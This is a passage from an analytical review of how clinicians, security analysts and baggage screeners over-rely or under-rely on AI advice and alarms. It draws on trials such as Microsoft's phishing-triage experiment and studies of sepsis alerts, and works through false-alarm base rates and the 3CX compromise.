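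Gaube and colleagues describe the 28% of radiologists who were wrong both times they received wrong advice as "susceptible". But two cases are too few to identify susceptible people, because if every radiologist had an even chance of being wrong each time, about a quarter would be wrong both times by luck. The participants also saw the advice before giving any answer of their own, so some of those errors might have happened without it. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how often doctors rejected correct advice after forming an opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues avoided that problem in a trial with 70 clinicians by having the clinician and the AI each assess the case independently first.

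More recent evidence also suggests that doctors care little whether advice comes from an AI or a human. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty received specialist-style consultation advice. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as human advice and followed it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. In an earlier simulation, described in Stanford HAI's *Doctors Receptive to AI Collaboration in Simulated Clinical Case without Introducing Bias* (2024), doctors who assessed actors with chest pain changed their diagnoses after advice from a ChatGPT-like assistant and made better decisions as a result.

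These studies are evidence against algorithm aversion in doctors, but not against under-reliance. People often give anyone else's advice less weight than their own opinion. A doctor who dismisses advice from specialists and from AI at the same rate shows no prejudice against AI, but may still dismiss a great deal of correct advice.

How researchers define distrust can also affect how much of it they find. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians both trusted wrong AI answers and distrusted correct ones. They made fewer of these errors with a system that used tools and showed its reasoning. The researchers asked physicians to rank answers by how far they would rely on them, and counted only the top-ranked answer as trusted. A physician who ranked two correct answers first and second would therefore count as distrusting the second, even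 if she would have followed either.

### Faster but no more accurate

Over-reliance was a more common error than under-reliance in ALLIANCE, a trial of a diagnostic chatbot. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues asked 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three difficult rheumatic diseases from written descriptions. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that half of them used the chatbot, Prof. Valmed, which is cleared for medical use in the European Union. The others could use any resource except a chatbot, according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

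Both groups improved by about the same amount. Doctors who used Prof. Valmed had the right leading diagnosis in 22.2% of cases before using it and 33.3% afterwards, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). In the other group, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 35.0%. The Prof. Valmed users were faster, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the other group, but they also became more overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, a larger increase than in their accuracy.

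The investigators found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Under-reliance may have been low partly because Prof. Valmed, working alone, ranked the right diagnosis first only a third of the time, which gave doctors little correct advice to reject. The trial therefore doesn't show how the same doctors would treat an AI that was right nine times out of ten.

Medical students did better in an earlier rheumatology trial by some of the same researchers. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a chatbot were more accurate than both students without one and the chatbot alone. The students with the chatbot averaged 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 seconds for those without it. They may have used the extra time to check the chatbot's answers, which the ALLIANCE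 doctors could hardly have done in a minute and a half. This is only a guess, since the two trials tested very different people.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even doctors who have been trained on AI. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Lahore of doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received some deliberately wrong suggestions scored about 12 percentage points lower than those who received only accurate ones.

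### Which doctors under-rely, and on what

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to a summary in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), people who were better than the AI at a task did better with its help than alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

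Over-reliance can't explain why a team does worse than its AI, because someone who accepts every recommendation scores exactly as well as the AI. The team does worse only if the person loses more of the AI's right answers than she corrects wrong ones. She may have rejected the right answers, misunderstood them or never received them. She may still have accepted about the right amount of advice overall, but in the wrong cases, like the analyst's colleague who trusted the software on test servers.

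The *Medical Economics* article is mainly about a *JAMA* essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors use these findings to argue for AI working without doctors. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They blame the teams' poor results partly on algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. Gaube's radiologists expressed that aversion, but it had no clear effect on their diagnoses. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have financial interests in medical AI: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

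The best evidence of under-reliance comes from specialists who interpret images in their own field and have already formed an opinion when a more accurate AI contradicts them. An experiment with 227 radiologists also found that they gave AI predictions too little weight. Rates vary widely even among specialists like these. The Barrett's endoscopists rejected 64% of the corrections they were offered, while the Seoul ear doctors rejected about 15%, so a hospital can't assume that its own staff's rate will match one found elsewhere. It also can't assume that senior doctors are the problem, because each of these two studies tested only three or four of them.

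Doctors working outside their speciality seem more likely to accept AI advice they should reject. Gaube's internal and emergency doctors were misled more often than the radiologists, and only about a quarter of the doctors in ALLIANCE were rheumatologists. It is harder to tell how doctors respond to advice from chatbots, because a score at the end of a case doesn't show what the chatbot told the doctor. For all-clears, the main evidence of distrust is the Danish staff's reports of their own confidence. To find out whether its doctors wrongly ignore all-clears, a hospital would have to compare what they did after each one with what the patient turned out to have.

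## How security staff respond to AI advice

The Danish emergency staff reported more confidence in an AI's warnings than in its all-clears. But in a trial Microsoft ran, an AI's all-clears influenced professional security analysts much more than its warnings did.

Most AI advice to analysts concerns triage, the decision to close or escalate each alert. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts may process tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost none of which are real break-ins. An analyst who overrules a correct warning (under-reliance) or accepts a wrong all-clear (over-reliance) misses an attack.

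### What security staff say about AI

The SANS Institute is an American organisation that trains security staff. Its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Managers usually define workflows, so this gap may not reflect resistance from analysts.

The other survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), covers 536 practitioners. When asked which AI decisions they had confidence in without human review, 49% chose classifying threats, 37% triaging alerts and 30% confirming that a threat is real. Whether 37% is too low for triage depends on how often the AI is right, and few respondents could know this, since only 25% track the share of real threats their AI catches and 17% track its false-alarm rate.

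About two-thirds of respondents said AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. These counts don't show how often the advice was wrong, because a team that remembers 20 bad recommendations may have followed thousands of good ones, and a team that ignored every recommendation could truthfully answer "never". The surveys also lacked the case-by-case records needed to measure under-reliance.

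Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Both surveys have sponsors, and Bromiley works for a security company, Prophet Security. The software company Elastic offers the report for download on its *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page. Elastic claims in the page's headline that the biggest AI risk is an analyst who trusts a bad tool, but the survey did not measure that.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, all of whom had used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Most wanted AI to assist them rather than decide for them. The interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, mainly because it could let an attack through. One manager expected staff to skip a review because the AI had been right so far, and then to skip it "again and again". A few interviewees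 admitted they did not always check the AI's output.

The same manager had a good reason to reject some warnings. An AI kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and it had no information about the backup schedule. This is another broken-leg case, and counting the dismissed warnings would have made staff look stubborn.

Thurner and colleagues also cite an analysis of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one centre asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding what they were looking at, rather than for a high-stakes decision. If that is typical, many analysts who use AI every day rarely get a verdict from it that they could wrongly reject.

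### Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had data on the AI's advice, the analysts' decisions and the right answers, which the surveys lacked. He works at Microsoft, which makes the AI agent he tested. Employees report emails they suspect of phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money), and the agent labels each one malicious or not malicious and gives a short reason.

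The trial included 167 outside security analysts, after Bono had excluded 13 people who scored below 40%. Each analyst judged 25 emails. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- 52 saw the emails in random order, without AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had judged malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 had their queue in the same order but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted it.

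The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so to see how analysts would react to errors, Bono reversed the verdict on some emails and attached a plausible reason for the wrong answer. He told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the queues he gave them.

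| AI's verdict | Truth | Emails per queue | Analysts right, verdict shown | Analysts right, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 4 | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 1 | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 19 | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 1 | 54% | 83% |

The agent's warnings had little effect. Analysts who saw them were slightly more likely to recognise malicious emails and slightly more likely to fall for a false alarm, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The all-clears had a large effect. Analysts who saw them made far fewer mistakes about harmless emails, but they missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI.

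Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the warnings. They spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the group without AI, so they seem to have used the warnings to decide which emails to examine more closely.

Unlike the system in the experiment, Microsoft's product resolves the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never review them. Bono estimated the effects of this without a separate experiment, by combining the analysts' decisions on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. On the original emails, where the agent made no errors, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. With the planted error rate and more malicious emails in the queue, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both estimates, about 83% of the improvement came from hiding the cleared emails and the rest from showing analysts the verdicts and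 reasons.

If the agent wrongly clears an email under this rule, no analyst can catch the mistake. At the planted error rate, analysts and agent together would have caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at four percentage points, which could be due to chance. Bono concludes that the rule does not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to show that.

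### Scoring the analysts' decisions

Bono's payment scheme makes it possible to calculate whether the analysts followed the agent's advice too little or too much. He gave them four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, because missed attacks do more harm than false alarms.

Take 100 emails that the agent flags as malicious, of which 80 really are. An analyst who accepts every verdict scores 80 × 4 = 320 points, or 3.2 per email. The analysts who saw the verdicts did worse:

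(0.88 × 80 × 4) + (0.46 × 20 × 1) = 291 points, or about 2.9 per email.

Participants overruled about 19 of the 100 verdicts, and about half of those overrulings were wrong. They lost four points for each wrong overruling and gained only one for each right one. So they under-relied on the warnings, even though they knew that 80% of them were correct. Accepting every warning would have been better for anyone who values catching an attack at least as much as clearing a harmless email.

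Now take 100 emails that the agent clears, of which 95 are harmless and five malicious. The expected scores are:

- with the verdict shown: (0.86 × 95 × 1) + (0.54 × 5 × 4) = 92.5 points, or about 0.93 per email
- without AI: (0.65 × 95 × 1) + (0.83 × 5 × 4) = 78.4 points, or about 0.78 per email

Showing analysts the all-clears helped under this scoring, but it also led them to catch fewer attacks, and four points may be too few for a caught attack. Per 100 cleared emails, showing the all-clear led to about 20 more correct decisions about harmless emails and 1.45 fewer caught attacks. Showing it therefore does more harm than good if catching an attack is worth more than about 14 correct decisions about harmless emails (19.95 ÷ 1.45).

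Many organisations would probably set the value higher than 14, because missing a phishing email may let an attacker into the company's accounts, whereas blocking a harmless one may delay an invoice. The break-even value also depends on how often the all-clears are wrong. It would be about 72 if 1% were wrong instead of 5% and analysts behaved in the same way.

The same method can test the rule of hiding cleared emails from analysts. Accepting every all-clear scores 0.95 per email, slightly more than the analysts scored when they saw the verdicts. But if catching an attack is worth more than clearing about five harmless emails, letting analysts review the cleared emails with the verdict shown is better. This comparison ignores the time analysts save by not reading those emails, which is the rule's main appeal.

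The same group of analysts therefore under-relied on warnings and over-relied on all-clears. A manager who looked only at the warnings might tell them to trust the agent more, which could make them miss more of the attacks it wrongly cleared. Telling them to be more sceptical because of the all-clears could instead lead them to overrule more correct warnings. A team needs to measure reliance on each kind of advice separately, and probably needs separate instructions for each.

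The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the result, and only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious. Each analyst saw just one wrongly cleared email, so the 46% and 17% figures represent about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The analysts who saw verdicts also reviewed all the flagged emails before the cleared ones, while the group without AI saw the emails in random order, so some analysts with verdicts may simply have been tired or less alert when they reached the cleared emails. Results from the group with the sorted queue but no verdicts could have helped settle this, but Bono's breakdown by type of error leaves that group out. Pay also depended partly on speed, which gave everyone a reason to accept a plausible all-clear.

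### Trust over a run of alerts

Bono told his analysts how accurate the agent was. In most jobs, people have to learn how accurate an AI is from experience, and they may give too much weight to their early experience. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people work through a simulated sequence of alerts with an AI triage tool that sometimes gave deliberately misleading recommendations.

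Participants who saw bad recommendations early tended to keep checking and overriding the tool, even after it began to perform well. Those who saw a run of good ones often came to accept nearly everything. Assertive wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation, sometimes even if they had been sceptical.

If a tool's accuracy is constant, the timing of its mistakes shouldn't affect how much an analyst trusts it. Suppose she expects it to be right nine times in ten, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had already seen it get nine of ten recommendations right. If the next one is wrong, her estimate should fall to 9/11, or 82%. After 20 correct recommendations, it should rise to 29/31, or 94%, the same as if the error had come last. If the tool has improved since the error, the error should count for even less. If she still overrides the tool as often as she did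 just after the error, she is probably under-relying on it.

However, the study is weak evidence that analysts behave this way. Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, and some participants were not professional analysts. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who encountered early errors with people who did not. Perhaps only some participants noticed the errors, in which case those who kept checking may simply have been more careful from the start. Malamas and Koutras also don't report how often the overrides were correct, and some of the checking was presumably worthwhile because the sequence contained planted traps.

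### Airport baggage screeners

Researchers know more about airport security officers, who search X-ray images of bags for weapons. The officers' work resembles alert triage because they make many quick decisions and rarely see a real threat. At many airports, software draws a frame around anything in the image that might be explosive.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated versions of this software. The software helped them little when they already performed well alone, and much more when they did not. They were also confident in the situations where they performed well, so their confidence was at least partly justified. How readily they acted on an alarm depended on what share of the software's alarms were correct. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear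 instructions on how to respond when that share is below half.

In a later experiment, Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Chavaillaz and colleagues analysed the work of 99 professional screeners at one airport (*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, 2025). Each screener judged 534 bags and had 15 seconds per bag. The software marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, so 60% of its alarms were correct.

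The screeners used the software well. Depending on the group, they found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, while the software found 75%. Even if the screeners found every bomb the software missed, they must also have found at least 87% of those it marked, so they rejected at most about 13% of its correct alarms. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed, so they evidently did not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a bag was safe. They also accepted correct alarms far more often than wrong ones.

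The screeners rejected few correct alarms, yet they rated their trust in the software at only about 3 out of 7 on average. A manager who saw only the questionnaire might have concluded that they were seriously under-relying on the software.

The software did cause one problem. In some bags that contained a gun or a knife, it marked a harmless object elsewhere in the image as a possible explosive. In the groups where this happened, screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching after dealing with the marked object. A screener could therefore correctly reject the alarm and still miss the knife because of it. An analyst who correctly dismisses an alert about one file might likewise overlook a suspicious login in the same log, though these studies did not test that.

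They propose sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search, without leaving that decision to the screener. Screeners would still examine the images for guns, knives and bombs that the software had missed. This is practical only if the second search can handle the number of false alarms.

### Identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on AI advice in a security task tested members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed friendly or enemy planes. After answering, participants usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

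People who knew least about AI switched their answers after about 20% of its suggestions. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this reading, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts come closest to relying on it the right amount.

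The switching rates alone can't establish this, because they combine changes to right answers with changes to wrong ones. The suggestions were also designed to be right only half the time. As in the hotel-review experiment, rejecting a correct one was therefore not necessarily unreasonable.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. Using a statistical model, they estimate that when the AI was wrong on one of the easier pictures, a cadet would switch to its answer 8% of the time and a member of the public 18% of the time. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as thoroughly tested, while the comparison group barely reacted to this description.

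These results suggest that the cadets were less prone to over-reliance, but not necessarily because of their military training. The cadets took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, which would make under-reliance much more common than over-reliance. This figure is probably a mistake. They describe these as cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they count 516 of them for the cadets. The cadets judged 1,180 easier pictures and received AI advice on about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The 516 cases must therefore include nearly all the AI's suggestions, whether or not they contradicted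 the cadet's first answer. Most of the supposed rejections were probably cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

### Where the evidence is thinner than in medicine

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies examine how signals such as an AI's stated confidence affect analysts' decisions. Thurner and colleagues call for experiments that compare senior and junior analysts with and without AI. Several such comparisons already exist for doctors, and those on ear and gullet disease show how many corrections the doctors rejected. None of the studies of security analysts described here reports this number. In the phishing trial, the only substitute for an analyst's first answer is the average performance of other analysts.

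Security also has no equivalent of the German screening study. Intrusions often go unnoticed for months, so an organisation may never connect one with the alert that an analyst closed. Even a complete record of what the AI advised and what the analyst did would often not show whether the alert was a real intrusion. Bono avoided this problem because a team of experts had examined all 93 emails in depth, which no organisation could do for tens of thousands of alerts a day.

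An analyst can often judge an email from its text, links and attachments, but judging a possible intrusion may require combining logs from several systems with knowledge of who normally uses them and why. The analysts in Bono's study came from outside Microsoft and judged emails sent to its employees, so they had little of this local knowledge. Analysts who have it might be right more often when they overrule a warning, and might also catch more of the attacks that an AI wrongly clears.

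## False alarms and the habit of ignoring warnings

Analysts and doctors dismiss many warnings because most warnings they see are false. Once they get used to false alarms, they may also dismiss a real one.

### Why an accurate detector raises so many false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 computer events, 100 of which are attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. That makes 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision is 99/1,098, or 9%. In general,

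precision = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the detector flags.

When attacks are rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on sensitivity. Catching every attack would raise this detector's precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while flagging 0.1% of harmless events instead of 1% would raise it to about 50%.

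Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small computer network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. A detector that caught both intrusions could wrongly flag only about one event in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson expected staff to ignore all the alarms at that rate, even if they had time to check them. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

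Hospitals usually look for more common events, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The American company Epic sells hospitals a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. The model flagged 62% of those and 12.4% of the others. Per 1,000 stays, that is about 20 correct alerts and 120 false ones, so 14.5% of alerts were correct.

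The sepsis model is a much worse detector than the hypothetical one for attacks, but its precision is higher because sepsis is 33 times as common as the attacks. If attacks were as common as sepsis, the attack detector's precision would be 77%.

The 14.5% counts each hospital stay once, but staff may see several alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap at four American health systems. Precision was 13% to 26% per stay, but only 2% to 4% for individual predictions of sepsis within four hours. A hospital that wants to know what its staff will experience needs the figure for individual predictions.

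### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, I the cost of investigating it and M the cost of missing a real case. If an investigation always prevents the harm, investigating costs I and ignoring the alarm costs pM on average. Ignoring it is therefore cheaper when

pM < I, or p < I ÷ M.

When precision is 9%, analysts investigate about 11 alarms on average for each real attack they find. If each investigation takes ten minutes, that is just under two hours' work. Ignoring a typical alarm makes sense only if a missed attack would do less damage than losing that much working time. Few successful attacks do so little damage, so low precision alone seldom justifies ignoring alarms.

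Lack of time can justify ignoring some alarms. Investigating all 1,098 would take 183 hours, and ten analysts working eight-hour days have only 80 hours a day. They should start with the alarms that are most likely to be real or that point to the most damaging attacks. On average, 9% of alarms are real, but the share can vary by source. Alarms about the nightly backup may never be real, while alarms about the payroll server may be real half the time. An analyst who ignores both because most alarms are false is wrong to ignore those about the payroll server.

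The harm counted for a miss should include only what a response to the alarm would have prevented. If a doctor is already treating a patient for sepsis, dismissing a correct alert does little harm. But doctors can learn something new from many correct alerts. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, the median correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics.

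### Acting on alarms and resting on silence

After many false alarms, people respond to later alarms more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. To study it, researchers separate two behaviours, which Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call compliance and reliance in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance is refraining from action while there is no alarm. This sense of reliance is narrower than reliance on advice in general, so "acting on alarms" and "resting on silence" are clearer names.

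In principle, false alarms should make people less willing to act on alarms, and misses should make them less willing to assume all is well when there is no alarm. In the example with 100,000 events, 91% of the alarms are false, but only one of the 98,902 events without an alarm is an attack. An analyst could reasonably doubt the alarms and still trust that an event without one is harmless.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is separate from their reliance on it. In the experiment, 32 students steered with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had alarms that were wrong in 40% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while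 the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

Students whose alarm had missed failures responded to correct alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm. Students who had experienced false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an alarm needed to report a failure. They still accepted 93% of the correct alarms, so they seem to have been checking the alarms rather than ignoring them.

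False alarms also made students less willing to trust the alarm when it was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even during silence they steered worse than the perfect-alarm group, probably because they kept looking at the gauge. Overall, they detected failures less accurately than students who had no alarm, although 56% of their alarms were correct, a higher rate than many security teams get.

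Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice false alarms at once but may not notice misses. Their groups had only eight students each, and other experiments have found that misses also make people less willing to act on alarms, though less so than false alarms do. People also don't always stop trusting a system when it raises no alarm. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial relied heavily on the AI's all-clears.

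### False alarms and harmless causes in security

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate.

The interviewees attributed most of these alarms to "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly flag an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. Other alarms were mistakes. One customer sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A better-written rule would stop the furniture alarms, but stopping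 the Java alarms would require giving the software information about which risks the company has accepted.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. New security software detected the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had disabled a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Many centres avoid such automation because an automatic response to a false alarm could disrupt the business.

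In a later study, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Its nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were attacks that failed, and only 0.01% were related to successful attacks. The alerts also could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. The centre keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, so it may see more failed attacks than a company would.

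More recent evidence suggests that analysts still have too many alerts. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 publications and report that analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too much on the severity scores. A skilled attacker can exploit each of these habits, for example by triggering only low-severity alerts.

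### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates between 49% and 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. Overriding can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians may then overlook alerts that could have prevented harm.

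A high override rate isn't necessarily under-reliance, though. At one academic medical centre that the 2025 review describes, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode exactly those 92% would have made no mistakes. The centre withdrew the system and made its criteria more selective, which cut alerts by 75%. Even if the new version kept every significant alert, only about a third of the remaining alerts would have been significant.

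*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most drug alerts from one hospital decision support system were correct in content, but many were not relevant to the patient.

Doctors override some narrowly targeted alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of them, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology. Nearly all the overrides (845) were for patients with an earlier painkiller of this type on record. For the other patients, doctors overrode only about 4% of alerts. Rather than dismissing alerts out of habit, doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated such a drug before could take it again, though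 that isn't always safe.

Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts matters too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and nurses with more alerts may simply have had busier shifts.

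Tuttle and colleagues could not measure overrides of sepsis alerts, because the model ran without showing them to staff. They expect that 24 false alerts for each correct one would probably be unsustainable in routine care.

### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023, many people mistook correct warnings about 3CX's desktop phone app for false alarms. Hackers linked to North Korea had put malicious code into the app, and 3CX said it had more than 600,000 customers.

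According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the security company SentinelOne saw a spike in detections from 22 March, and its software automatically blocked the 3CX app. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government advisory, dates the first detections to the same day. Over the following week, customers used 3CX's forum to ask about the warnings. Moderators seemed to blame SentinelOne and told customers to contact it. The security company Fortinet reported that many organisations took the warnings for false alarms and set their security software to exempt the app.

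On 29 March, another security company, CrowdStrike, publicly reported the attack. 3CX confirmed it the next day and told customers to uninstall the app. 3CX's *Security Incident Update* begins its account on 29 March, with reports from a third party, but the company's chief executive, Nick Galea, had seen a warning the week before. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, he said that security products flagged such apps "quite frequently", so the company "didn't take it that seriously". Mandiant, the firm 3CX hired to investigate, later found that the compromise had begun in 2022, when an employee installed software that hackers had tampered with (Krebs on Security, 2023).

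Galea's staff checked the warning by uploading the app to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged it. But antivirus programs often fail to recognise new malware, so this was weak evidence that the app was safe. Suppose the warning had a 5% chance of being real. If the programs would clear new malware 90% of the time and harmless software every time, a clean result would lower that chance only to about 4.5%. Since a mistake could expose hundreds of thousands of customers, even a much smaller chance would have justified a proper investigation.

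### Remedies and their price

Hospitals and security teams can reduce false alarms in several ways. The table applies four of them to the detector with 1,098 alarms. The first row is based on the original example, and the other rows use invented figures to illustrate each remedy.

| Arrangement | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 |
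| Higher threshold | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| Graded warnings: urgent | 90 | 100 | 47% | 1 if staff check both grades; 10 if they check only urgent ones |
| Graded warnings: low priority | 9 | 899 | 1% | (see above) |
| Related alerts grouped into cases | 20 cases | 180 cases | 10% | 1, plus any in cases that staff wrongly dismiss |
| Second AI screens the alarms | 94 | 100 | 48% | 6 |

Raising the threshold avoids 908 investigations but misses nine more attacks. If the team would otherwise have investigated every alarm, this is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed attack is less than the burden of about 101 investigations. But if the team has time for only 200 alarms, the higher threshold lets it investigate all 190 and find 90 attacks, compared with about 18 if it picked 200 of the original 1,098 at random.

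If the detector's probabilities are calibrated, a team can derive the threshold from its costs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* recommends escalating an alert when its probability of being an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 1/11, or 9.1%, probability of an attack. In a simulation, escalating only alerts that scored 70% or more led to more missed attacks. The simulation included no real analysts, so it doesn't show whether they would apply such a strict threshold.

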